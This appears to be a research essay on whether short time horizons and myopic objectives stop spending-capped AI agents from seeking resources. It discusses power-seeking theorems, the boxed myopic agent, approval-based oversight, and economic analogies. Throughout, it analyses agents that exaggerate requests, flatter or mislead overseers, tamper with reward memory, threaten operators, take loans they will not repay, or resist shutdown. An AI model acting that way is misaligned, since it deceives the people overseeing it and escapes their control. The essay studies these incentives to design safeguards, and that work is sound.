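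Without a terminal value, an agent that works in monthly episodes has no reason to maintain a service during the last week of the month, even if the owner will need it the next month. An accurate terminal value solves this problem by including the asset's later worth in the objective. The project is worth 32.6 credits to an agent with γ = 0.95 and no end date. If the one-day agent's objective includes that amount for the project, both agents make the same choice. A buyer who would pay that much tomorrow would have the same effect. A short horizon therefore limits investment only if the objective, or whatever the agent has learned to value, does not include the assets themselves.

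If the terminal value is inaccurate, the agent may pursue the asset at the expense of the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies reward functions that mix the reward for being in a state with the value of what the state leads to. In its example, even a slight mixture makes an agent perform very badly by the intended measure. This happens when highly rewarding states are hard to return to and states useful only as a means are easy to return to.

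Money can meet both conditions. As an invented example, suppose that completing a catalogue earns a one-time reward of 100 and uses up the agent's savings, and that the objective mistakenly adds a reward of 1 for every day the agent still has savings. An agent that keeps its savings forever collects a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this total is 10, so the agent completes the catalogue. Above γ = 0.99 it is more than 100, so the agent never completes it. The same error therefore changes the agent's behaviour only when its horizon is long enough.

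### Power and the discount factor

Money, credit and influence are useful for many goals, so one can ask how patience affects an agent's interest in them without knowing what its goal is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it in environments with a finite number of states, where a goal is a reward for each state. The power of a state s, which they write in capitals, is

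POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest discounted return the agent could obtain from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over a range of possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it already is. The discount weights from the next step on add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor at the front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without that factor, POWER would grow with γ only because a patient agent counts more steps.

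Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. Neither figure depends on γ. But if the agent can stay in its current state and must return to it after each visit to the other, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to about 0.58 at γ = 1, because having to leave the second state matters only when the agent gives weight to later rewards.

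Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are best for most goals. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider all its rearrangements. Suppose one action leaves open a copy of every option that another leaves open, plus others. Under certain conditions on the layout of the environment, the first action is then optimal for most of the rearrangements. This result holds for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the advantage can disappear, because an agent that looks only at the next state may have no reason to prefer either action.

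Another result requires less symmetry and applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future (the case γ = 1). These agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes, and so tend to avoid being shut down. The paper conjectures from these results that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources.

Keeping options open is favoured at γ = 0.1 as well as at 0.99. The 10-credit project needed a γ of at least 0.88 because investing has a cost. In the paper's main example, the agent comes to a fork and gives up no more by entering one branch than the other. If it must give up reward to enter the branch with more options, γ matters again. Suppose an agent can go directly to a state and stay there, or spend one step earning nothing and then choose between two other states. With random rewards as before, the second option is best for a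 fraction 2γ/3 of goals, which is one third at γ = 0.5 and more than half only when γ is above 0.75. So the theorems don't imply that a capped agent with a short horizon will invest in resources.

The results also assume that goals are drawn at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but suspect it is hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Even with random goals, gaining POWER isn't always the best move. In one of their examples, an agent with γ = 1 can go to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with 2/3, and the less powerful state is the better choice for two thirds of goals. The more powerful state would be a detour for an agent that wants something the less powerful one already offers. Gathering more resources would be a similar detour for a capped agent whose budget already covers its task.

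The discount factor can also change which action gains more power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that can go up, go down or stay where it is. Going down leads to the most POWER when γ is close to 0, but when γ is close to 1, staying put leads to the most and going down to the least. At γ = 0, with random rewards and predictable moves, POWER depends only on how many states the agent can reach in one further step, while near γ = 1 it depends on where the agent can eventually settle. Turner suggests that short-sighted agents might accumulate short-term power and patient ones long-term power. By analogy, a short-sighted agent under a spending cap might want cash or a quick loan, while a patient one would rather build a reputation.

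Turner also proves that a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1) can't expect any action to increase its POWER. Such an agent loses nothing by waiting, so if it could build a profitable business next month, its POWER already includes everything the business would let it do. The 10-credit project therefore adds to this agent's income but not to its POWER. POWER doesn't measure wealth, and an agent that grows rich may only be using opportunities it already had.

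This depends on the agent being able to find the best plan. Turner and colleagues define another version of POWER for agents that can't. They illustrate it with a state that offers more outcomes than a neighbouring state, but two of those outcomes can each be reached only by a single action out of an astronomical number. An agent that plans perfectly has more POWER in that state, but one that learns by trial and error may have more in the neighbouring state, where it can find the outcomes. They also caution that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the full state.

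Edouard Harris and Simon Suo examined the effect of γ in simulated gridworlds, where an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. They gave each cell a random reward between 0 and 1, computed the best policy, and averaged the results over many sets of rewards to find each cell's POWER. For a short-sighted agent in a maze, POWER was highest at the junctions, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. All the junctions had roughly the same POWER, wherever they were in the maze.

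As Harris and Suo raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, POWER gradually became concentrated in a few central cells. For example, a junction near one edge and another near the centre gave the agent the same number of immediate moves. But the agent needed at least 10 steps to reach the far corner from the junction near the edge, while it could reach any cell in 7 or fewer from the one near the centre. This difference mattered a great deal to a patient agent but little to a short-sighted one. A larger grid of 220 cells showed the same pattern.

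POWER doesn't always increase with the planning horizon. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a state's POWER falls from 2/3 to 0.58 as the horizon grows. Harris's claim that POWER always increases may still be true in his mazes, where a patient agent can walk to the best cell and stay there. The better-supported finding is that patience changes which positions are valuable. If the same is true of resources, patient agents may compete for a few widely useful ones while short-sighted agents settle for whatever is nearby. Harris raises this possibility but draws no firm conclusion from experiments with a single agent.

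Moving towards the centre of a maze takes time but uses no budget, so the experiments can't show how much an agent would spend to reach a better position. They also measure how valuable positions are, not where an agent with a particular goal would go. In a reply to a reader, Harris suggests that such an agent would first gain POWER and then use it all up pursuing its goal, much as the reinvesting agent accumulates capital first and then only produces. He calls this hypothetical and proposes testing it by plotting an agent's POWER at each step of its path.

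## Can borrowing or selling assets take the place of patience?

An agent that cares only about today and tomorrow can still gain from the 10-credit project if it can sell it tomorrow. On day 1 the first payment is three days away, so a buyer with γ = 0.95 and no end date values the income at

2γ³/(1 − γ) ≈ 34.3 credits.

The agent can spend 10 credits on day 0 and sell the project for up to 34 on day 1, before any customer has paid. At a price of 34, this is worthwhile even if the agent values a credit tomorrow at only a third of a credit today.

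Borrowing against the income can have the same effect. Suppose lenders charge about 5.3% a day, the rate at which a credit tomorrow is worth 0.95 credits today. The project's income is worth 32.6 credits on day 0. An impatient agent can borrow that amount, put 10 credits into the project and spend the other 22.6 on its task immediately. The debt grows to 38 credits by day 3, and from day 4 the project's income of 2 credits a day covers the interest. A patient agent would build the same project with its own money and keep the income.

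The economist Irving Fisher published the general result in 1930. If everyone can borrow and lend freely at one interest rate, which investments are worth making depends on that rate and not on the investor's patience. According to HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment*, a firm first chooses the investments with the highest present value (their later income discounted at the market rate, minus their cost). It then borrows or lends so that its owner can spend the proceeds when he or she likes. Economists call this the Fisher separation theorem because the choice of investments is separate from the owner's preferences and from how the firm finances them. The 10-credit project is worth making at any interest rate below about 13.6% a day.

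This result holds only if agents borrow and lend at the same rate. If an agent pays 20% a day to borrow but earns only 5% on savings, its decision depends on how it would fund the project. If it has to borrow, the project's income is worth 5.8 credits to it, so it doesn't build. If it can use savings that it would otherwise lend out, the income is worth almost 35 credits, so it builds. Patience matters again because a patient agent is more likely to have savings.

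### Short-lived owners of long-lived assets

The buyer on day 1 doesn't have to be patient either. It can sell the project on day 2 for 36.1 credits to someone who sells it on day 3 for 38. Each earns 5.3% for holding it one day. A chain of owners with two-day horizons could keep a service running for years, as long as each owner expected the next one to pay.

They would also have a reason to maintain it. If 1 credit of upkeep today stops the income from falling permanently from 2 credits a day to 1.8, it adds 3.8 credits to tomorrow's price. An owner who plans to sell tomorrow should pay for the upkeep, provided the buyer can tell whether the owner did so.

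Economists use overlapping-generations models, in which each generation's lifetime partly overlaps the next's, to study exchange between short-lived people. *An exact consumption-loan model of interest* (Samuelson, 1958) describes people who work early in life and then retire, in an economy where goods don't keep. Workers want to give up some goods now in return for goods in retirement, but the retired people who want the workers' goods won't live to repay them. Money solves this problem because workers can accept it from retired people and later spend it on goods that younger workers produce. It pays no income in the model, so people hold it only because they expect the next generation to accept it.

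A known end date reduces the value of a paid service less than it reduces the value of money. If everyone knows that the service must close after day 13, it will make ten payments and is still worth 13.8 credits on day 1, more than it cost. Money with a known last day would be worth nothing, because nobody would accept it on that day, so nobody would accept it the day before, and so on back to the start.

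One agent can sell to the next only if their episodes overlap. If they don't, someone who is there throughout, such as the company that runs both agents, has to take over the service and pay the first agent before its episode ends. The payment would serve the same purpose as an accurate terminal value.

### What a capped agent can sell or borrow

Current law doesn't generally let an AI agent own property, so the permit agent's service belongs to the company that runs it. A careful buyer would want that company's consent. The agent might be able to hand over passwords or the keys to a wallet without asking, but the company could then try to take the service back, and the buyer should pay less because of that risk.

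Other assets are harder to transfer. An agent can't easily sell a manager's trust, because the manager trusts that particular agent. A repayment record likewise describes one borrower. The agent could sell its whole account with the record attached, but lenders would stop relying on such records if they noticed accounts changing hands. The possibility of resale therefore gives agents more reason to build services, software and data than to build a reputation.

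The buyer also has to be able to check what it is buying. On day 1 the project has no customers, and nobody knows more about the project's prospects than the agent. Suppose the agent could make a convincing fake for 1 credit. If it cares only about days 0 and 1, it gains 33 credits by selling the fake and 24 by selling the real project. Buyers who expect this will refuse to pay for either, so the agent won't build the real one.

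A buyer can protect itself by waiting for evidence, but then the agent selling the asset needs a longer horizon. If the buyer wants to see three days of receipts, the earliest sale is on day 6, and the agent needs a horizon of seven days instead of two. If the buyer wants five days of receipts, the agent needs nine days, which is the project's break-even horizon without any sale. Selling the asset can therefore replace patience only to the extent that the agent can prove the asset's value before it has paid for itself.

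Access to loans is limited too. Floe's loans require a deposit larger than the loan, so they can't fund a project for an agent that has no money. The Credex prototype raises an agent's credit limit as the agent repays, so it lends little at the start, when an impatient agent most needs the credit. Fisher's result assumes that agents can borrow freely, which neither arrangement allows.

Even a successful sale helps only if the agent can spend the proceeds in time. Under a cap on all spending, like the one on Circle's wallets, the 34 credits might buy nothing. Under an allowance cap, they usually buy something. For the agent that produces 20√x units from x credits and has 25 credits a day, paying for the project lowers output on day 0 by about 23 units, and spending the 34 credits raises output on day 1 by about 54.

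An agent acting alone will rarely meet all these conditions, but its owner can meet most of them. The company already owns the service, can inspect the code and the accounts, and can add credits to the agent's budget in exchange for a finished asset. So whether a short-sighted agent invests depends largely on what its owner is willing to pay for.

### Costs that arrive after the horizon

A short horizon discourages actions whose costs come before their benefits and encourages those whose benefits come first, which include several ways of getting around a spending cap. The table compares four invented actions for an agent that doesn't discount the future and can't sell or borrow against its assets.

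| Action | Day 0 | Later | Horizons at which the agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the 10-credit project | −10 | +2 a day from day 4 | more than 9 days |
| Do useful extra work for the manager | −5 | +1 a day from day 6 | more than 11 days |
| Take a loan | +20 | −30 on day 10 | 10 days or less |
| Exaggerate a request to the manager | +15 | −1 a day from day 1 | less than 16 days |

An agent with a five-day horizon would take the loan and exaggerate the request, but decline the other two. It would take the loan even if the repayment were 300 credits, because it gives no weight to day 10. Exaggerating a request uses up goodwill that the agent, or an earlier one, built through honest requests. An agent with discounting and no deadline gains from the loan if γ is below about 0.96 and from the exaggeration if γ is below about 0.94.

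Myopia therefore changes which uncapped channels an agent uses. A myopic agent is less likely to build a business or a good reputation, and more likely to run up debts and use up whatever trust it already has. An owner who wanted a myopic agent so that it wouldn't build a business or reputation would also need to restrict how it uses debt and trust, for instance by not allowing it to borrow.

Lenders have their own reasons to restrict borrowing. They can set the repayment date within the agent's horizon, but this may not be enough. Repaying is itself an investment, because the agent gives up credits when the loan is due in order to borrow again later. A myopic agent will default unless the lender can take the money without its cooperation, for example from a deposit or directly from customers' payments.

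The lender also has to control how the agent uses the loan. An agent that cares only about today would do better to spend all 32.6 borrowed credits on its task than to put 10 of them into the project, even though this would leave the lender with a claim on a project that doesn't exist. The lender could prevent this by paying the project's suppliers itself.

Charging more interest to cover defaults can drive away the borrowers who would repay. If half of the borrowers never repay, a lender who advances 20 credits to each has to collect 40 from each of the others to recover its money. Patient agents may refuse those terms, which would leave the lender with myopic ones, who will accept any terms that take effect after their horizon and then don't repay. Small first loans limit the loss, and a borrower that repays several of them shows that it gives some weight to the future or that someone is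 making it repay.

If the company that owns a myopic agent guarantees its debt, the agent can borrow, because the lender can ignore the agent's horizon and rely on a company that will still exist when the debt falls due. The owner still faces the problem that the guarantee solves for the lender.

### Governors in their last term

State governors in the United States are in a similar position, because they spend and borrow for a state that outlasts them. Some states bar a governor from standing again after one or two terms, which removes one reason to care what voters will think at the next election. *Politicians II* (Lai, 2025) gives a simple model of this. Effort e reduces the governor's payoff by e²/2 and improves the results that voters see. If another term is worth R, and better results raise the chance of re-election at a rate p′, the governor chooses e = p′R. In the last term the governor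 cannot be re-elected, so e = 0.

Besley and Case used term limits to test a model of this kind on governors from 1950 to 1986 in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995). They treated the limits as a source of differences in how much governors discount the future. Lai explains that their regression compares years when a state's governor could run again with years when the governor couldn't, controlling for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected all states in the same year. Taxes and spending responded to a binding limit when the governor was a Democrat.

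LSE's *Political Agency Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives figures from a similar regression for 1950 to 2000. State spending per head was about 3.4% higher when the governor couldn't stand again, if the coefficient is a difference in logarithms. In 1982 dollars, income taxes were $11.62 per head higher and total taxes were $9.05 higher, though the estimate for total taxes narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The effect on spending was 4.6% under unified government and about 1% under divided government, which suggests that other officials can restrain a governor who no longer faces voters.

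Term-limited governors also tend to be in a different term from those who can stand again, so experience could explain part of the difference. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) separated the effect of experience from that of being able to stand again by studying states that moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit. Among first-term governors, those who could stand again had about 5% lower spending and 4% lower taxes than those who couldn't, and economic growth was almost 0.7 percentage points higher. Governors in a second and final term also did better than first-term governors who couldn't stand again, which Alt and colleagues attribute to experience and to voters having removed weaker governors. This would also explain why Besley and Case later found that the effect of term limits had faded, since by then most term-limited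 governors were in their second term.

In the same comparison, the interest rate on state bonds was about 0.06 percentage points lower under first-term governors who could run again, which saves roughly $580,000 a year on a billion dollars of debt. When Alt and colleagues left out the governors who were in office when the limits changed, the difference rose to 0.14 points. Lenders may have been reacting to the governor's incentives or to the state's better finances. The difference is small, perhaps because the state still owes the money after the governor leaves.

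Someone else can also suffer the political damage. Besley and Case report in a working paper that the Democratic party appears to lose votes after a Democrat's final term. Like the owner of a myopic agent, the party is still there to face the later consequences.

These effects are far smaller than the model's drop from some effort to none. Governors still have reputations, later careers and beliefs about good policy, so a final term doesn't make them myopic in the strict sense. A tax increase isn't always short-sighted either, since a governor who no longer needs votes may be free to do something unpopular and useful. The studies show that behaviour shifts when one reward for goodwill disappears, but not how an agent with no other reason to care about the future would behave.

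### Roving and stationary bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) applies similar reasoning to rulers. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a stationary bandit, who controls one territory and expects to stay, takes only part of what people produce so that they will produce more for him to tax. He also gains by protecting them from other thieves. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

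The stationary bandit behaves this way only while his horizon is long. A ruler who expects to leave soon gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield before he goes. If a farm is worth 100 and yields 4 a year in tax, a ruler who doesn't discount should seize it if he expects to rule for less than 25 years. Olson adds that a ruler who cares only about the next year also gains by refusing to repay his debts and by printing money. Those two actions correspond to the last two rows of the table, in which the agent gets the benefit now and the harm comes later.

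A ruler usually can't sell his position, so he can't collect the value of a well-run country when he leaves. Inheritance is a partial substitute for a sale. Olson argues that a king who cares about his heirs has a longer horizon, which benefits his subjects.

His evidence is mostly historical examples. Even in his theory, a long horizon doesn't guarantee good treatment, because the stationary bandit still sets taxes to maximise revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that rulers such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. The prediction about horizons depends on the goals of the ruler or AI agent.

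Olson also gives an example of institutions replacing patience. Elected leaders may have even shorter horizons than dictators, yet people in stable democracies sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. Independent courts make this possible by enforcing the agreements whoever is in office. A dictator's promise to repay is less believable because no court can overrule him. Likewise, an enforceable claim on an AI agent's income or assets would reassure a lender more than evidence that the agent is patient.

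### Should an agent discount at the market interest rate?

In an online discussion of myopic AI, one participant argued that a rational agent should end up with a discount rate that matches reality, such as the real interest rate. Under Fisher's conditions, this is true of the agent's investments. Agents with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 should both accept the 10-credit project at an interest rate of 5.3% a day and reject it at 20%.

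It is also correct about how the agent trades a credit today against a credit tomorrow, if returns diminish. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 has 100 credits a day for two days, can borrow at 5.3%, and produces 20√x units from x credits. It does best by borrowing about 54 credits on the first day and repaying 57 on the second, so it spends 154 and then 43. Another credit would then add 0.80 units on the first day and 1.53 on the second, which is worth 0.76 after discounting. The ratio of 0.80 to 0.76 is 1.053, which equals one plus the market interest rate.

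However, the agent is no more patient than before. Its γ is still 0.5, and it spends more than three times as much on the first day as on the second. This isn't irrational, because γ is part of what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent with γ = 0 would borrow as much as it could repay from the second day's credits and spend everything at once, so for that agent the two values never become equal.

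If agents can't borrow freely, even the claim about investments fails. If the agent with γ = 0.5 can't borrow against the 10-credit project or sell it, the income is worth a quarter of a credit to it, and it should decline the project whatever the market rate is. Most capped agents are closer to this case. Their owners can set an interest rate for them by buying finished assets at a stated price or by lending against future income. The agents will then invest according to that rate, provided they can't take the money without doing the work.

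## Does a myopic objective stop a capped agent from investing?

An agent that can't sell its assets or borrow against them has to wait for an investment's returns, so a short enough horizon should stop it from investing. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) make the strongest version of this argument in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They describe a learning agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, that eventually has no reason to seek power in the outside world, however intelligent it is. The agent is a mathematical construction that needs far too much computation to run.

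### The boxed myopic agent

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing text on a screen, and after each action the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while its one door is closed. If someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

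The agent chooses its actions to maximise its expected total reward for the rest of the current episode.

Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to start a business on its behalf. The operator can't do this until the door opens, and by then the episode is over and the agent has all the reward it will get for that episode. The business might bring more reward in later episodes, but the agent gives those no weight. The same is true of any other change it could make outside the room. It may still want influence inside the room, because winning over the operator can raise its reward before the episode ends.

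A low discount factor gives weaker protection than boxing. An agent with γ = 0.5 per day declines the 10-credit project when it pays 2 credits a day but would accept if it paid more than 80, whereas the boxed agent declines at any rate of return.

The agent must also believe that outside resources are useless to it, because it acts on what it has learned about the world, which may be false. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the computer stores the operator's rewards as numbers in its memory. The agent might come to think that its true reward is whatever number the memory holds, and trick the operator into starting a process that changes the number after he leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does.

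Their solution is to make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, each extra unit halves the weight. A theory in which the outside world doesn't change until the episode ends uses no memory to track it during the episode, so it should need less memory than one in which outside events change the current rewards.

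The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The agent chooses its actions only for the reward in the current episode.
- Nothing it does can change the outside world in time to affect that reward.
- Nobody tampers with the computer.
- The agent's list of possible theories includes the true one, both for the world and for the human mentor who chooses its actions in exploratory episodes.
- Any highly accurate theory in which the agent can raise its current reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true theory.

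Cohen and colleagues prove that, if β is small enough, the agent will very probably reach an episode after which it always plans with a harmless theory. They don't prove how long this takes, but they argue informally that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

The assumption about memory has little evidence. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked at successful agents for ten simulated tasks and found that agents for tasks with more variables tended to have wider neural networks. The network for a task with 2 variables was 20 units wide, while the networks for two tasks with 24 variables were 400 and 1,600 units wide. They call this evidence preliminary. A closer test would compare a task with a larger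 task that contains it, but they found no such data.

### Investments that pay within a short horizon

A capped agent can't work in a sealed room, because it has to deal with suppliers to buy anything, but the part of the argument about its objective still applies. A permit agent with one-day episodes gives no weight to a service that takes five days to build, though it may have other investments that pay off the same day.

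The argument about memory is harder to apply to an agent that buys data and model calls. Such an agent has to predict how its suppliers will respond, so a theory in which the outside world does not change would be inaccurate. A preference for theories that use little memory therefore no longer leads the agent to conclude that outside resources are useless. The owner has to make them useless in practice and let the agent learn this from experience.

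An agent with a myopic objective can still have a reason to invest if the income arrives within the episode. Suppose it can pay 10 credits for a small web service that brings in 2 credits an hour, starting the next hour. If it buys the service in the first hour of a ten-hour episode, it collects 18 credits and gains 8. The owner could remove this incentive by holding customers' payments in an account that the agent can't use until the next episode.

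Holding payments doesn't stop others from repaying the agent with work. The permit agent might spend $2 of its allowance helping another team's agent, which then catalogues 30 permits for it that afternoon. The permit agent could have catalogued only 10 with that $2, so it gains 20 without receiving any money. To prevent this, the owner would have to stop others from doing the agent's work or leave their work out of its score.

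The person who sets the allowance is in much the same position as the operator in the sealed room. If the permit agent can get another $10 today with a one-line request, it can finish 50 more records today, so even a very myopic agent has a reason to ask, flatter or exaggerate. The owner can remove this incentive by fixing the allowance before the episode starts and letting nobody change it until the episode ends.

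Cohen and colleagues consider a more serious kind of pressure, in which the boxed agent threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, partly because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. An agent with its own payment account can act outside without him, so that reason doesn't apply.

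Long episodes also make investment worthwhile, but only for an agent that isn't sealed in. Cohen and colleagues set a time limit only to keep episodes from lasting forever. The agent in their room would have no use for outside income even in a ninety-day episode. The permit agent, which has customers, would gain 1,200 records over ninety days by building its service. To deter investment, its owner has to end the episode before the quickest available investment breaks even, and may not know which investment that is. If customers start paying by the minute instead of by the month, a one-day episode that used to be short enough may become too long.

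The agent also must not be able to extend the episode. If the episode ends when the agent reports that it has finished, the agent can delay the report until an investment pays off. Ending the episode at a fixed time prevents this.

An asset that earns nothing before the episode ends can still be worth acquiring if the objective scores it. A terminal value does this explicitly, but accounting rules can have the same effect unintentionally. Suppose an objective counts each dollar of revenue as five records, and a customer will pay $365 for a year's access to a service that doesn't exist yet. If the accounts record the whole sum when the customer signs, an agent that spends its one-day episode winning the contract scores 1,825, compared with 100 for cataloguing. If they record one dollar for each day of access, winning the contract adds at most 5 to that day's score, so the agent does better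 to keep cataloguing.

The argument holds again if the owner scores only the records that the agent finishes during the episode. The same limit must apply to informal scores, because a manager who rates the agent's work at the end of the day may rate it higher because he is pleased with the new contract.

A quick sale or a loan can turn later income into money that the agent can spend now. The owner can forbid both, or hold the proceeds, along with customers' payments, until the next episode.

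### When an overseer approves each action

A designer can also make an agent myopic by having an overseer score each action when the agent takes it and training the agent to choose the highest-scoring action. The agent then has γ = 0, so any concern for the future has to come from the overseer.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that a myopic objective doesn't remove the incentive to gain resources. For the agent to do long tasks well, the overseer has to approve actions because he expects good results from them. Money and influence help produce good results, so he will often approve of acquiring them too.

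For example, with γ = 0.95, the income from the 10-credit project is worth 32.6 credits on the day of purchase. An overseer who uses the same γ to value future income scores the purchase at 22.6, after subtracting the cost, and declining at 0, so an agent that cares only about today's score buys the project.

Ngo also shows that any set of approval scores M matches some ordinary reward R, in the sense that a patient agent maximising R would choose the same actions:

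R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

Here M(s, a) is the score for action a in situation s, and the last term is γ times the highest score available in the next situation, s′. Buying the project scores 22.6. The best action the next day scores 34.3, because the income is a day closer. So R is 22.6 − 0.95 × 34.3, or about −10, which is the project's cost. The overseer has added up the costs and income in advance.

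Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, accepts that perfect approval scores could be turned into perfect rewards, and that training an agent on approval needn't make it think myopically. He defends approval on the grounds that people make mistakes, and that small mistakes are less dangerous in approval than in reward. Most simple rewards give a capable agent a reason to gain resources and control, whether or not the designer intended it. An overseer approves of this only if they think it is right.

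Shah and Ngo discuss an agent whose task is to collect berries. If its reward is the number of berries, taking over the world could help it collect more. Ngo says the agent has the same incentive if an overseer approves whatever he expects to produce more berries. Shah replies that the overseer would see the agent trying to take over the world and disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo answers that an overseer who can notice the attempt could just as well give the agent a negative reward.

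Shah thinks people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards. Ngo agrees for tasks where people already know what the agent should do, but not for agents that invent strategies whose value nobody can judge in advance. They agree that they mainly disagree about whether an overseer can judge actions without estimating their results. Shah thinks this is possible if the overseer is more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He has continued to work on this approach. According to AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, he co-wrote a paper on MONA, a method that combines myopic training with far-sighted approval.

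### Approving a revenue stream

Suppose the permit agent asks its manager for five days to build the paid service. The manager expects the service to produce 1,200 more records over the ninety days, so he approves, and the agent builds it. Ngo is right that myopia didn't prevent the investment. But the manager knows about the service, and he could have refused, limited its size or required the agent to close it at the end of the project. An agent working for a ninety-day reward would have had the same reason to build it without asking.

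A mistake in the manager's forecast might also do limited damage. If the service earns $1 a day instead of $4, the agent recovers 425 of the 500 records it gave up, so it ends up 75 records short. By contrast, the reinvesting agent produces nothing if its objective wrongly weights leftover capital as heavily as output.

This comparison favours Shah because the two mistakes are of different kinds. A manager who wrongly valued capital as highly as output could approve reinvestment every day and end up with the same empty catalogue. Approval helps in that case only if he notices that the catalogue isn't growing and changes his mind. An owner who watched a reward-trained agent equally closely could change the reward. Approval's advantage is that the agent can't go ahead without someone's judgement, whereas a reward can keep encouraging the wrong behaviour when nobody is watching.

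The manager's judgement also depends on what the agent tells him. Cohen and colleagues point out that their boxed agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. A myopic agent that proposes a service has the same incentive, because it gains from the manager's approval today and loses nothing if the income is disappointing later. It may exaggerate its income forecast and persuade the manager to invest in services that a patient agent with the same information would reject. The manager needs a forecast from someone who doesn't benefit from his approval.

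The overseer could instead wait to see some results before giving a score, which Shah suggests would make approval more accurate. Ngo objects that the agent's early actions might mislead the overseer about how good the later situation is, so that he approves all of them. Waiting also brings back the problem that income can arrive in time to count toward the score. The 10-credit project breaks even after nine days, so if the overseer scores it on more than nine days of results, the agent buys it even though the agent's own γ is still 0.

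Alex Turner replied to Ngo that a plan with many steps might be harder to get approved than a single action. If the manager has a one-in-five chance of wrongly approving each of five days' work, and the mistakes are independent, all five get through about once in 3,000 attempts. Ngo answers that the mistakes aren't independent, because the overseer judges every step by the same expected outcome. If one bad forecast causes all five approvals, the chance is still one in five. The manager is therefore better protected if different people review different stages, or if he makes a new forecast each day.

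An overseer can also avoid judging results by training the agent to do what he would have done. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised this as an exception to Ngo's argument about manipulation. The agent's score depends only on how closely its action matches the overseer's choice, so it gains nothing by making a proposal sound better than it is. Ngo accepts the point but doubts that such agents would be competitive. This method doesn't prevent investment either, because if the manager would have built the service, an agent that copies him well will build it too.

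### What myopia does by itself

Myopia removes one reason to invest, the benefit that comes after the horizon. Sealing the room can't replace myopia, because an agent that cared about later episodes could persuade the operator to start a business today and benefit when he returned. Holding a capped agent's income until the next day also has little effect if the agent is patient. With a thirty-day horizon, the agent would still gain 40 credits from the 10-credit project, compared with 42 if it could spend the income at once.

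Myopia isn't enough without the sealed box either. Cohen and colleagues describe a variant of their agent in which, at the end of each episode, the operator estimates how likely some event is, and the agent tries to make that estimate as accurate as possible. They write that without the box, this agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster. Its objective covers only one estimate, but power might improve that estimate if the agent could gain power in time.

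Ngo accepts in principle that myopia has another benefit. A myopic agent, unlike a patient one, would have no reason to work towards a position from which it could raise its own scores. He doubts this matters much in practice, because an agent is unlikely to discover such an opportunity by accident during training. For a capped agent, the equivalent would be spending weeks winning over whoever sets its budget, another investment whose benefit would come only after a short horizon had ended.

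The effect of a one-day horizon therefore depends on how quickly an investment pays. It stops the permit agent from building a five-day service or slowly earning a manager's trust, as long as nobody scores, buys or approves the unfinished work. The agent still has an incentive to buy a web service that pays within hours, trade favours in the afternoon or ask for a larger allowance. Only the owner's rules about payments, help and budgets can remove those incentives, and the owner must revise them whenever the agent finds a faster way to be paid.

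## Do trained models have the time horizon their designers intended?

The case for myopic objectives depends on an agent choosing its actions by the objective its designer wrote. But designers can set an objective only indirectly, by choosing a training signal, such as a reward for each day's records, and training an agent to score well on it. Such an agent may still act for the sake of later days, either because the training method favoured this without the designer noticing or because the agent learned a goal with no end date.

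### Agents that invested with γ = 0

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether agents that receive reward only for the present step learn to act for the next one. They built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. In the usual game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the other player's move is the agent's own previous action, which the agent can't observe. The rewards are:

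| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| It cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

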